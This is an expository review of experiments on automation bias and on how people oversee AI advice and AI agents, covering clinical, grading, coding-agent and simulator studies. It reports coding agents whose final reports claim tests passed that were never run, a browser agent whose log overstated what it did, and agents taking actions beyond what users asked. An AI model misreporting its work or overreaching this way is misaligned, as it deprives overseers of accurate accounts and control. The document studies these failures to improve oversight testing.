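In an earlier experiment, *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) planted errors in suggestions that radiologists believed came from an AI system. They asked 27 radiologists to score 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. The suggested scores were correct for the first ten mammograms, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, and wrong for 12 of the other 40.

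| Radiologists' experience | Scored correctly when the suggestion was right | Scored correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| High | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The least experienced radiologists were the most likely to follow the AI when it overstated how suspicious a mammogram was, an error that could lead to an unnecessary biopsy.

All the radiologists had the AI's suggestions, so these figures don't show how much harm the wrong ones did. If the least experienced radiologists would have scored half the mammograms correctly on their own, wrong suggestions lowered their accuracy by about 30 percentage points and right ones raised it by about as much. If they would have scored 75% correctly, nearly all of the difference between their accuracy with right and wrong suggestions is harm from the wrong ones.

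In a 2025 study, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms, which are bulges in weakened arteries, in 20 brain scans both with and without AI. When the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, the least experienced readers judged the scan unremarkable in only 7 of 30 readings, compared with 19 of 30 for the same scans without AI. The number fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced readers. Each group had so few readers that one unusually cautious person could have produced much of this pattern.

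Both studies suggest that experience gives some protection. In AI Frontiers, however, Morey, Rayo and Woods say that neither years of experience nor familiarity with AI reliably predicts who will recover from its mistakes. The participants in their nurse study were mostly undergraduates, so it is weak evidence about long experience. But hospitals shouldn't rely on seniority. The most experienced group in the mammography study had worked for more than 15 years on average, according to RSNA, the radiological society that published it. They scored fewer than half the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was wrong.

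### Wrong advice from language models

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025) reports a randomized trial in which physicians could choose whether to consult a language model that gave reasons along with its answers. Forty-four physicians in Pakistan had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictitious patients. All had completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Half of them could consult unaltered recommendations from OpenAI's ChatGPT-4o. For the other half, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six patients.

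Three physicians graded the answers without knowing which group each participant was in. The group given error-free advice scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for the group given flawed advice. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. For the diagnosis that participants ranked first, the adjusted difference was 18.3 points.

A single wrong recommendation probably had a larger effect. If the scores average all six patients, and the two groups did equally well on the three with unaltered advice, wrong recommendations reduced the accuracy of the first-ranked diagnosis by about 37 points on the other three. According to NEJM Clinician, only about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, so some physicians never saw the advice.

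The trial shows that wrong advice can still mislead doctors who have taken a course in AI literacy. It can't show whether the course helped, because all the doctors had taken it. No group worked without ChatGPT, so it's also unclear whether doctors given the flawed advice did worse than they would have done alone.

A 2026 trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested a nudge intended to make physicians match their scrutiny to the accuracy of the LLM's advice. Seventy-two AI-trained physicians evaluated six cases, and some of them received the nudge. Such a nudge could also raise the false-alarm rate.

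Wrong advice can change how doctors manage a patient even when they have read the image correctly. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026), radiology residents assessed breast images alongside risk estimates from a language model, some of them wrong. The wrong estimates led to worse management decisions but didn't significantly reduce the accuracy of the residents' BI-RADS scores. In 19.4% of the cases they scored correctly, residents changed the patient's management to follow the wrong estimate. They gave a wrong score but chose the right management in only 4.3% of evaluations.

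A tester who recorded only the scores would have concluded that the residents resisted the bad advice.

### Changing only the label

People might follow wrong advice because it comes from a machine, or because they find any suggestion hard to ignore. To separate these explanations, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (*Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, 2026) gave teachers identical advice and varied only its stated source.

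The researchers showed 1,339 Greek teachers a student's answers to a five-part exercise, with each part marked correct or incorrect so that the teachers could work out a fair grade. They told the teachers that the work had already received 5 out of 10, and randomly attributed that grade to either a colleague or an algorithm. Some teachers saw work with four correct parts, which deserved an 8, while others saw work with only one, which deserved a 2, so the 5 was either too harsh or too lenient. The researchers then asked the teachers for their own grade.

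| Suggested grade | Average distance from the fair grade, "colleague" | Average distance from the fair grade, "algorithm" |
|---|---|---|
| Too harsh (5 instead of 8) | 1.38 points | 1.58 points |
| Too lenient (5 instead of 2) | 1.93 points | 1.81 points |

When the grade was too harsh, teachers corrected it less if they thought it came from an algorithm. Goulas and his coauthors estimate that the remaining error was 22% larger in that case, after adjusting for differences such as the teachers' subjects and counties. Without the adjustment, it was 14% larger. When the grade was too lenient, the label made no significant difference. The estimate for lenient grades is too imprecise to rule out an effect as large as the one for harsh grades, but a combined analysis did find that the label mattered more for harsh grades.

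The suggested grade of 5 was three points from the fair grade. Teachers who thought this harsh grade came from a colleague corrected only about half of the error on average, leaving 1.4 points, even with every mistake marked for them. Labeling the grade as an algorithm's added 0.2 or 0.3 points to the remaining error. Most of the problem in this experiment was therefore a tendency to stay close to any suggested grade. If a hospital replaced its AI system with a fallible colleague, nurses might overlook many of the colleague's errors too.

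The researchers' explanation for the effect is less convincing than the effect itself. They attribute most of the effect to teachers seeing the algorithm as more competent when it was harsh. But teachers rated the algorithm's ability below the colleague's in both scenarios. They also gave these ratings after choosing their grades, so they may have been justifying those choices. The effect appeared stronger among younger teachers and those confident with technology, but these differences were uncertain.

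Huang and colleagues use the same idea to compare AI with a familiar test. They showed Danish physicians a diagnostic signal of fixed accuracy, presented either as an AI prediction or as the result of a dipstick urine test. This comparison is perhaps more useful to a clinic, since a new AI tool will often replace or accompany an existing test.

### Comparing the team with the better of the two

These experiments show that wrong advice does harm, but right advice also helps, so a buyer wants to know the overall effect. Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together.

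On average, human-AI combinations did better than people alone but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI. Combinations did worse when the task was to make a decision and better when it was to create something, such as a text or an image. They tended to outperform both people and AI alone when the people were better than the AI to begin with, and to do worse than the AI when the AI was better. One likely reason is that people who are better at a task than the AI can also tell more easily when it is wrong.

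Most of the experiments predate today's language models, but later clinical studies have had similar results. In a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies, cited by Medical Economics, physicians working with AI did no better than the AI alone.

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found that AI predictions didn't improve the average performance of professional radiologists, partly because the radiologists gave the predictions too little weight. The radiologists also treated the AI's prediction and their own reading as independent evidence. Suppose that half of all patients have a disease, and that the radiologist and the AI each put one patient's chance of having it at 80%. If their evidence were independent, the combined chance would be 94%. But if both are responding to the same shadow on the X-ray, the AI's agreement adds almost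 no evidence, and the chance stays close to 80%.

A single habit can lead radiologists to give AI too little weight in one study and follow its errors in another. Suppose a radiologist puts the chance of disease at 40%, the AI's estimate is 90%, and she moves halfway toward it, to 65%. She has given the AI too little weight if the patient is ill and too much if the patient is healthy. Telling her to trust the AI more, or less, would correct one mistake and worsen the other, so she needs some way to tell the two patients apart.

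### What recorded cases leave out

On a real ward, a clinician might find an AI's error by listening to the patient's chest, questioning a relative or ordering another test, but a participant with a recorded case can't do any of these. Agarwal and his coauthors found that radiologists improved when they received contextual information about the patient. An experiment that leaves out such information removes one of the main advantages people have over the AI, and so may underestimate how many errors they would catch.

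The lack of time pressure probably has the opposite effect, as the lack of other tasks did in the 1993 complacency experiment. The physicians in the 2025 trial had an average of 12.5 minutes per patient and no other duties.

Participants also know that researchers are watching. Some will look harder for mistakes than they would at work, while others may assume that nobody would give them a faulty tool. Like the laboratory volunteers, they have little at stake. Goulas and his coauthors, for example, donated €0.50 to charity for each completed survey.

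Errors are also far more common in these experiments than in most products that hospitals would consider buying. The suggestions were wrong for 12 of 40 mammograms in the main part of the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, and for three of six patients in the language-model trial. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) warns against applying the mammography figures directly to practice, partly because the AI was simulated. The diseases are often unrealistically common as well. Half of the women in the study by Al-Bazzaz and colleagues had cancer, compared with fewer than one in a hundred in ordinary screening. The visual search experiment suggests that people might catch an even smaller share of errors when errors are rare.

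In a 2026 experiment in *PLOS Digital Health*, reported by Digital Health Insights, medical professionals judged a treatment for an invented disease on patients whom an AI system had wrongly classified as more or less sensitive to it. They still tended to trust the classification after seeing results that contradicted it. This casts some doubt on whether professionals learn when to distrust an AI from the outcomes they eventually see for some of their patients. Trials in live screening clinics are closer to ordinary work, but they don't include planted errors.

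## Experiments on checking the work of AI agents and language models

A radiologist who doubts an AI system's score can look at the mammogram again. It is harder to check the work of an AI agent, a language model that carries out a whole task by itself and may run programs, search websites and edit files. The person who asked for the work often looks only at the result, which seems complete even if something in it is wrong. She has no gauge reading or drone turning the wrong way to alert her, so she has to suspect a specific problem and then find or produce evidence about it.

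### What a reviewer has to go on

Agents usually finish with a short report on what they did. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) compared such reports with the logs of 5,115 sessions in which coding agents worked for real developers. A typical session had 59 actions, and a typical report made four claims. On average, the reports referred to 9.4% of the actions.

A report that mentioned every action would be as long as the log, so some omission is unavoidable. The larger problem is that a reader can't tell which claims have anything behind them. One report claimed that all tests passed, although the agent had only searched through the test files and never run them. When a human coder compared 99 claims with the logs, only 36 had an action to support them. (These were claims that simple matching rules had failed to settle, so the share among all claims is probably higher.)

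Comparing the report with the agent's original plan doesn't help much either. When agents departed from their plans, their reports tended to resemble the plan more than the work, so the comparison could miss the departure.

The full log, by contrast, contains too much. *HANSEL* (2026) examined 96 runs in which agents answered questions by browsing the web. The average run had about 12 steps, and only three of them contained evidence that a reviewer needed to check the answer.

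### Thirty-six programmers and a coding agent

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people find failures hidden in finished code. Thirty-six people who knew Python each did six short programming tasks, in two rounds of three. In each task, they told a coding agent to write one function, and could then read, test and correct the code before handing it over.

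Each round had one task with correct code, one with a silent defect and one with a visible failure. The visible failures made automatic checks fail, and a comment pointed out the problem. Code with a silent defect passed the same checks. Participants had to get the checks to pass before moving on, but the instructions warned them that the checks covered only basic functions.

In one task, the agent had to write a function that adds up a customer's charges, subtracts refunds and leaves out cancelled charges. The silent defect was that the function ignored refunds. Someone who entered a $50 charge and a $50 refund would get a balance of $50 instead of zero, which would make the defect obvious. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal it.

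Participants resolved 10 of 36 silent defects in the first round and 18 of 35 in the second. (One task had no usable result.) The researchers traced each of the 71 tasks through the steps from looking to fixing to find out where the unresolved ones went wrong.

| Step | Tasks that reached it |
|---|---|
| The agent delivered code with a silent defect | 71 |
| The participant looked beyond the automatic checks | 65 |
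| She checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Her check produced evidence of the defect | 35 |
| She understood what the evidence meant | 30 |
| She fixed the defect | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects in other ways, for a total of 28. Of the 43 defects that remained, 29 were in tasks where the participant did no extra checking or checked only in a general way, for example by asking the agent to "check" its own code. So in most failures, the participant never asked a question that could have exposed the defect. Telling participants to check more carefully would probably not have helped much, because nearly all were already checking something.

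The last two steps, recognizing a defect and correcting it, need different remedies. In five tasks, participants had the evidence in front of them but didn't recognize what it meant. In four, they recognized the defect and failed to correct it. A tester who wants a detection rate should count those four as detections, since the reviewer could have sent the code back.

### Feeling careful and being careful

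Dissanayake and colleagues distinguish three kinds of oversight. Perceived oversight is how carefully and successfully people think they have evaluated the agent's work. Behavioral oversight is what they visibly do to seek or weigh evidence, such as running tests or rereading the requirements. Effective oversight is whether they find and fix the planted defect.

Participants rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 tasks (79%) with an unresolved defect. After the first round, the researchers showed them how their solutions had performed, but average confidence on silent-defect tasks hardly changed, falling from 4.17 to 4.09.

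Ratings of thoroughness were more informative, at least when comparing one person's ratings across tasks. Sixteen people resolved one silent defect and missed the other, and on average they rated themselves 0.93 points more thorough on the task where they succeeded. Differences between people meant little because some people give higher ratings than others. A manager could perhaps learn something from a drop in one programmer's ratings, but not from comparing two programmers' ratings.

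The researchers also looked for signs of success in timing, typing, gaze and heart rate. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't. This difference has limited use as a warning sign because anyone who finds a defect also spends time fixing it. A fairer comparison would measure only the time until the participant first suspected the defect. Participants who succeeded also spent a larger share of the time not typing (62% against 43%). They may have been reading and thinking, but they could also have been waiting or distracted.

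Gaze was an unreliable indicator of success. Across all silent-defect tasks, participants' eyes came to rest less often per minute when they succeeded, but the pattern reversed among the 16 people who had one success and one failure. The overall difference therefore seems to reflect differences between people rather than how a person's gaze changes when she checks well. Heart and breathing measures from a smartwatch didn't distinguish success from failure at all. An employer would gain little by buying such sensors to find out whether reviewers were paying attention.

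Participants who were more skilled with Python resolved more of the silent defects. The six beginners resolved 17%, the 23 intermediate programmers 39% and the seven advanced programmers 57%. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

Kaufman and Murali (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, found the same gap between confidence and accuracy when programmers judged assertions written by a language model. An assertion is a line of code that states what must be true at a certain point, for example that a balance is never negative. Eighty-six Python programmers judged correct assertions with 74% accuracy and incorrect ones with only 49%, yet they reported similar confidence in both. If each judgment was a yes or no, they had a detection rate of 49% and a false-alarm rate of 26%, which gives a d′ of about 0.6. The pharmacist in the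 earlier example caught little more than half the errors, but had a d′ of 1.90 because she raised so few false alarms.

### Whether a visible failure wakes people up

A visible failure might make people examine the next piece of work more closely. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects (50%) in tasks immediately after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 (9.1%) when one task with correct code came in between. If this is right, a single success is enough to restore people's trust, and they check more closely for only minutes after a failure.

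The evidence is thin, however. The 11 tasks came from six people, and some defects were far harder than others, with success rates ranging from 8% to 75%. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for task difficulty, but they call it suggestive rather than conclusive. The counts also differ slightly, since the two groups add up to 13 resolved defects, but the paper's overall rate of 40% for silent defects that came after a visible failure implies 14 of 35. One more success among the 11 would double that group's rate to 18%.

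The improvement from the first round to the second is based on more people but is harder to explain. Participants looked beyond the automatic checks equally often in both rounds. The share who recognized the defect through a well-chosen check rose from 31% to 54%, so they seem to have become better at choosing what to test and interpreting the result. By then they had practiced and seen their own mistakes. One participant said their first results suggested "there might be a trap in the questions".

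People resolved 28% of the silent defects in the first round and 39% on average across both rounds. The first-round result is probably the better guide to what an unwarned person does, as with the first-failure effect. The tasks with correct code could also be used to measure the false-alarm rate, which is the share of correct functions that people reject or needlessly rewrite.

### When assistance makes people agree with the model

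Many outputs of language models can't be tested by running them, as code can, and one idea is to have AI help people judge them. Shi and colleagues tried this on 3,957 questions with known answers, such as whether a factual answer was right or whether a plan for a robot was safe. They collected 35,613 judgments from 416 paid raters. At least three people answered each question in each condition, and the most common answer counted as the group's answer.

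Some raters worked alone. Others saw three candidate answers from Anthropic's Sonnet, each with a short reason. In a third arrangement, Google's Gemini divided the question into parts, filled in the ones it was confident about, and left the rest to the rater.

| Assistance | Accuracy on all questions | Accuracy where the model was wrong | Change where the model was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three candidate answers from Sonnet | 62.5% alone, 61.7% assisted | 36.7% alone, 20.6% assisted | Up 7.3 points |
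| Questions divided up by Gemini | 62.5% alone, 64.5% assisted | 36.2% alone, 21.8% assisted | Up 11.5 points |

The small changes in overall accuracy combine two larger changes that partly cancel out. Sonnet working alone was right on 65.3% of the questions, so it was wrong on 347 of every 1,000. Raters working alone answered about 127 of those 347 correctly, but with Sonnet's candidates they answered about 71 correctly, a loss of 56. They gained about 48 correct answers on the questions that Sonnet got right, so overall they answered about eight fewer correctly. If an organization employed the raters to catch Sonnet's errors, giving them its candidates would have reduced the number they corrected by almost half.

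Offering alternatives did little to prevent this. When Sonnet's preferred answer was wrong but another of its three candidates was right, raters who chose from the list picked the right one only 11% of the time in one set of questions and 16% in another, even though the candidates appeared in random order. Dividing up the questions also left people with less to do than intended. In the largest set, Gemini filled in 96% of the parts, so raters mostly reviewed its answers.

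The results on robot plans are the most worrying for safety work. Raters working alone judged 89.7% of detailed unsafe plans correctly. Accuracy on these plans fell to 81.2% with the candidate answers and 84.9% with the divided questions, while accuracy on safe plans rose. This pattern would fit assistance making people more willing to call any plan safe, although a change in their ability to tell safe plans from unsafe ones could also have contributed.

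Shi and his coauthors warn that these comparisons are observational and don't estimate the effect of the assistance. They collected the conditions in separate studies, and their records don't establish that they assigned people at random, so the groups may have differed in ability or effort. "The model was wrong" refers to an answer the model gave on its own, which wasn't always the advice the rater saw. For some questions, the model could search the web only when it worked alone. Still, the randomized trial with physicians in Pakistan also found that people follow wrong advice, so differences between the groups probably don't explain all of the loss.

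The researchers also describe two mistakes they caught in time. In one set of questions, they had at first collected about seven unassisted answers per question but only three assisted ones. This made working alone look better than it was, because a majority of seven is more accurate than a majority of three. If each person is right 60% of the time and they err independently, a majority of seven is right 71% of the time and a majority of three 65%. In another set, their software silently discarded 25.8% of the unassisted answers, but only 0.08% of the answers to divided questions, because people had typed them in an unexpected format. This produced most of the apparent benefit of dividing up the questions. A hospital could easily make either mistake in its own test and would not see it in the final percentages.

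### Remedies that researchers have tested

A better display might help reviewers find the evidence in a long log. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) first watched 12 employees of a large technology company use Magentic-UI, an agent that carries out tasks in a web browser. One participant used it to order a pizza, garlic puffs and fries. The participant believed the log, which recorded three added items, but the browser showed that the agent had added only two.

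The researchers then built a display that listed each requirement of the task with a green check mark, a yellow question mark or a red X. It also stated the agent's assumptions and linked every item to the relevant screenshot. Another 12 employees each judged eight answers, half of them wrong, using the old display for four and the new one for four. They correctly judged 35 of 48 answers with the old display and 37 of 48 with the new one.

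The published averages imply that even this small gain came from rejecting fewer correct answers, not from catching more errors. They fit only if people caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each display, and rejected two correct answers with the old display and none with the new one. People found errors faster with the new display, in 230 seconds on average instead of 271. But they were also more confident when they missed an error, averaging 4.82 out of 7, compared with 3.64 with the old display. The experiment had too few people to rule out a moderate effect on accuracy in either direction.

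Confidence may have been higher because the check marks came from the agent's own reasoning, so a requirement that the agent had wrongly recorded as met also got a green mark. The drone operator in the earlier example had the same problem with a map that shaded unsearched ground as searched. Highlighting the useful steps in a log, as *HANSEL* proposes, would save reviewers time, but a display cannot highlight a test that the agent never ran.

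Explanations have not done better. Kaufman and Murali gave programmers explanations of the assertions in ordinary language and found no overall benefit.

Another approach is to have people approve an agent's actions before it takes them. Constant requests for approval may tire people, so *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested whether people could set rules in advance. In the experiment, 113 people without a software background supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved or rejected every action, another had an AI model review the actions, and the third set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something.

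The rules reduced requests from 18 to 10.9 per person, but people with rules blocked a smaller share of the excessive actions than people who decided on every action (20.1 percentage points lower) or the AI reviewer (14.5 points lower). They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most of the decisions themselves. They had personally approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead.

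The result contradicts the assumption that people who get fewer requests will consider each one more carefully. Yan can't identify which feature was responsible, because the three arrangements differed in several ways. Perhaps setting rules made people feel they had already dealt with the risk. A supplier that advertises fewer interruptions hasn't shown that its product is safer.

The comparison also shows that having people decide on every action is a weak safeguard. At four rules per person, the 140 rules imply 35 people, who together faced 245 excessive actions and let about 60% go ahead. If the group that decided on every action blocked about 20 percentage points more, it still let through about 40%.

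### Paid raters, short tasks and real operations

As in the earlier experiments, participants had little at stake, and many were not experts in the work they were checking. Dissanayake's participants were 19 to 35 years old, and most rated their Python as intermediate. One said the tasks felt too low-stakes to be worth much effort. Shi's raters earned $15 for an estimated hour of answering questions about subjects they had not chosen. By contrast, a developer who has maintained a billing system for five years would probably think of refunds immediately.

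Other differences make the tests easier than real work. A function of a few lines fits on one screen, while an agent may change dozens of files in an afternoon. Failures were also frequent, as the agent's code was faulty in four of the six programming tasks and half the answers in the test of the new display were wrong. Grunde-McLaughlin and her coauthors note that many participants checked an answer by doing the task themselves in the browser. Several wanted an easier way to check because they wouldn't make that effort in everyday life.

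These experiments also test only part of how people control an agent. Dhanorkar and Passi (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers and found four kinds of oversight: restricting agents in advance, planning the work with them, watching it as it happens and reviewing the finished product. A developer who has agreed with the agent beforehand on how to handle refunds may never receive the faulty function, so a test that starts with the finished code could underestimate how well she controls the agent. It could also overestimate her control if helping to plan the work makes her less critical of the result.

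The largest gap in these experiments concerns the effects of extended use. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that using agents over long periods wears down the abilities people need to oversee them. It says that agents produce more material than anyone can follow, that frequent requests for approval teach people to approve without reading, and that people who no longer do the work lose the skill to recognize when it is wrong. If developers then train new models on feedback from these users, the models could learn from careless approvals. The paper recommends that developers build in deliberate pauses and displays that help people regain situation awareness, and that employers train people to recognize fatigue, rotate them between duties and keep their professional skills in use.

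This position paper draws on other people's studies and doesn't test its proposals. Experiments that last an hour or two can't settle the question either. Dissanayake's participants improved during the session, but they had just seen which of their solutions had failed, and people at work may wait months for such feedback or never get it. A direct test would follow the same reviewers for at least six months, plant a few failures in the agent's work at the beginning and the end, and include some tasks for the reviewers to do without the agent. If they did those tasks as well as before but caught fewer of the agent's failures, they would have stopped checking closely. If they did worse on both, they might also have lost the skill.

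## Full-scale simulators with trained crews

Nuclear plants, airlines and air traffic services train their staff in full-scale simulators, which are working replicas of the control room, cockpit or radar room. Testers can also use them to try out an AI system. Licensed operators, pilots or controllers work through scenarios that last an hour or more, with their usual procedures and colleagues. A computer model of the plant or airspace responds to everything they do, so a mistake at minute 20 may still cause trouble at minute 50. Unlike a doctor reviewing a recorded case, a crew can also gather more evidence, for example by phoning a technician.

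### A regulator's procedure

The nuclear industry has a formal procedure for such tests. *Human Factors Engineering Program Review Model* (O'Hara, Higgins and colleagues, 2012), usually known as NUREG-0711, sets out what the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) expects from companies that want to build a plant or modify a control room. The last test it describes is integrated system validation, which builds on a method that O'Hara, Stubler and colleagues (1997) described in *Integrated System Validation*. Before this test, engineers compare each display and control with the operators' tasks and with design guidelines. Crews then have to show that the equipment, software, procedures and people work together well enough to run the plant safely.

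NUREG-0711 is older than today's AI systems, but it covers much of what is needed to test them. It calls for scenarios in which sensors, displays and automation fail, and scenarios in which people must monitor an automatic system that matters for safety. It also includes sudden rises in workload after a quiet period and, where possible, conditions that cause fatigue, such as night shifts.

The National Academies left open how large a change must be before the team needs to be tested again, and the NRC gives a partial answer. It expects validation for any change that may alter the operators' tasks, make them harder, or affect displays and procedures in ways that could harm performance. A minor change that should have little or no effect on workload or the likelihood of error may not need validation. An update that only makes an AI model more accurate would be a borderline case, because the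 screens stay the same but the crew may check its output less.

### Letting the AI fail by itself

The most realistic way to make an AI system fail in a simulator is to give it the kind of input that would make it fail in real operations.

In a pressurized water reactor, hot radioactive water flows through thin tubes in a steam generator and boils a separate supply of clean water. If a tube breaks, radioactive water leaks into the clean side, where radiation monitors normally detect it. In an example from the NRC, a tube breaks when the monitors have also failed. The crew sees only slight changes in pressure and water level, which could have other causes, and must use its knowledge of the plant to work out what happened.

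Testers who add an AI system that ranks the likely causes of abnormal readings may not have to script a wrong answer. If the system relies heavily on the radiation monitors and these are stuck at a normal value, it will probably rank a broken tube too low. Here is an invented script for such a test.

| Minute | Event in the simulator | What testers watch for |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The crew takes over a plant at full power and starts a routine pump test | Normal work |
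| 25 | The radiation monitors stick at their last normal reading | Whether anyone notices that the readings have stopped varying |
| 40 | A steam generator tube starts to leak | When the crew first mentions the falling reactor pressure |
| 43 | The AI system ranks a faulty valve first and a broken tube sixth | Whether the crew looks for evidence against the valve |
| After 43 | If the crew asks for a water sample, a tester playing the chemistry technician reports radioactivity 15 minutes later | Whether and when the crew asks |
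| 90, or when the crew has isolated the leaking steam generator | The scenario ends | Whether the plant stayed within its safety limits |

The scenario includes the water sample so that crews can discover the error. Otherwise, the test would measure nothing. The NRC wants testers to prepare answers to the questions a crew is likely to ask people outside the control room, but accepts that testers won't anticipate all of them.

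Testers can start an event at a set time or when the plant reaches a certain state. The second option is often fairer when crews work at different speeds. For example, if the leak began only after a crew had finished half the pump test, slow and fast crews would be equally busy when it started.

A real model may also get the answer right. If one crew changes the pressure early, the AI system might rank the broken tube first, and that run would not show how the crew handles a wrong ranking. Testers should rehearse the scenario several times with the model running, and report how many crews received a wrong ranking.

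The choice of scenarios can determine a test's result in advance. The NRC warns applicants against relying too much on scenarios that they expect to go well, that are easy to set up, or that follow a textbook accident. It also requires a validation team that took no part in the design. An AI supplier testing its own product would be tempted to choose all three kinds of scenario, since they are cheaper and make the product look better.

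### Briefing crews without warning them

The crew must not learn from the briefing that the AI system will be wrong. Testers can honestly say that equipment may fail, as it does in the plant, and ask the crew to handle the shift as usual. The NRC wants every crew to receive the same detailed instructions because small differences in wording can change how people perform.

Testers can also give the failure away while the scenario is running. The NRC mentions subtle cues from test staff, who may expect a certain result. Participants may themselves want the new system to pass or fail, try to do what the testers seem to want, or work harder because someone is watching.

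The NRC excludes designers, people who took part in earlier evaluations, and crews chosen because they are especially good. It wants training to resemble what plant staff receive and to continue until performance changes little from one trial to the next, but without practice on the test scenarios. This ensures that crews know how to use the system, but it can't reproduce the trust that builds up over a year in which the AI has nearly always been right.

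If the AI system failed in every scenario, crews would soon learn to doubt it. Some scenarios should therefore include correct advice, preferably advice that looks surprising at first. Including correct advice also lets testers measure the false-alarm rate. Crews from the same plant talk to each other, so it makes sense to ask each crew to keep the scenarios secret until the last crew has finished.

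### How process experts score a crew

Before the first run, plant experts list the tasks a crew must perform in each scenario and decide how accurately or quickly it must do them. They then compare this list with their observations, the simulator's records and the video. Tasks the crew leaves out are errors of omission. Actions that depart from the list may be errors of commission, although a good crew sometimes finds a solution the experts had not thought of.

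The NRC uses pass/fail measures to decide whether it can accept the design, and diagnostic measures to help explain the result. Applicants must state the basis for each criterion, which can be an engineering requirement, the performance of an existing system or of many earlier ones, or expert judgment. In the tube leak, a pass/fail criterion might be that the crew isolates the steam generator before it overfills, with the time limit based on an engineering calculation. The time the crew took to doubt the AI's ranking would probably be a diagnostic measure.

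That division could let a dangerous AI system pass. A crew might isolate the right steam generator because its written procedure led it there, without anyone noticing that the AI had suggested the wrong cause. The design would pass because the plant stayed safe, but the next leak might not match a procedure so well. A test of a human-AI team should therefore have a separate pass/fail criterion for detecting the AI failure.

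The NRC also expects applicants to measure situation awareness and workload. If two measures of the same thing, such as a questionnaire and an observer's rating, disagree, the applicant should find out why. Someone other than the original analyst must check the analysis. The applicant must also resolve every problem that a pass/fail measure reveals before the design is accepted.

### Controllers with a faulty conflict aid

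Air traffic controllers watch for conflicts, where two aircraft will come too close to each other. Ulla Metzger and Raja Parasuraman (2005) gave experienced controllers an aid that predicted conflicts. The study simulated Free Flight, a plan for pilots to share responsibility with controllers for choosing their routes.

In the first experiment, the aid was reliable, and controllers performed better and had a lower mental workload with it than without it. In the second, the aid was inaccurate, and controllers were better at detecting a particular conflict without it. The harm from the aid missing that conflict, or giving wrong advice, seems to have outweighed its help elsewhere.

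The evidence for the second result is weaker than for the first. Among 20 controllers, a difference as large as the one observed would occur about one time in seven if the aid had no effect (p = 0.14), compared with about one time in a hundred for the benefit of the reliable aid (p = 0.01). Controllers also always worked with the less reliable aid last, so practice should have helped them, but they may have been tired. The study didn't measure situation awareness, so it's unclear whether controllers failed to see the two aircraft converging or saw them and assumed the aid would have warned them.

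The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) measured situation awareness in a 2002 simulation with 16 certified controllers. They handled two levels of traffic using paper strips for each flight, electronic strips that indicated conflicts, or software that predicted conflicts and let them test a new route before using it. Awareness was lower with more automation. This doesn't prove that the controllers would have missed a failure, since awareness predicts performance only weakly.

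Both results are consistent with the laboratory experiments that Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues pooled, in which more automation improved routine work but made failures harder to handle.

### Nuclear crews without the trade-off

Researchers call this trade-off the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. Jamieson and Skraaning looked for it in a full-scope nuclear simulator and didn't find it (*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, 2020).

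Eight licensed crews of three tested the plant's pressure relief system using software that guides operators through procedures. Each crew used a manual version and three versions that automated progressively more of the procedure. In each scenario, a valve stayed open when it should have closed. The results differed from the laboratory findings in almost every respect.

| What the laboratory trade-off predicts as automation increases | What happened in the nuclear simulator |
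|---|---|
| Routine performance improves | The researchers didn't measure it |
| Workload falls | No effect |
| Situation awareness falls | It rose |
| Performance after a failure gets worse | No effect |
| Operators feel more out of the loop | They did |

Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the laboratory model "has little to offer designers of complex human–machine systems". They generally prefer evidence from realistic work. In a reply to another researcher, they explain that their approach grew out of twenty years of realistic simulator studies and that they doubt the predictive value of many models.

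### Whether the experiment tested the effect

The researchers behind the laboratory findings disagreed. In 2020, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, praised the realism of the experiment but argued that it couldn't support so strong a conclusion. ("DOA" stands for degree of automation.)

Their most important objection is that the valve failed while the software kept working. The lumberjack effect concerns people who depend on an aid that then disappears or makes a mistake. Software that keeps working might well help a crew deal with a stuck valve, and more capable software might help more. A hospital would have the same problem if it tested a sepsis dashboard only with patients whom the model scored correctly. Even if nurses responded well to every patient who got worse, the hospital wouldn't know whether they could catch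 a wrong score.

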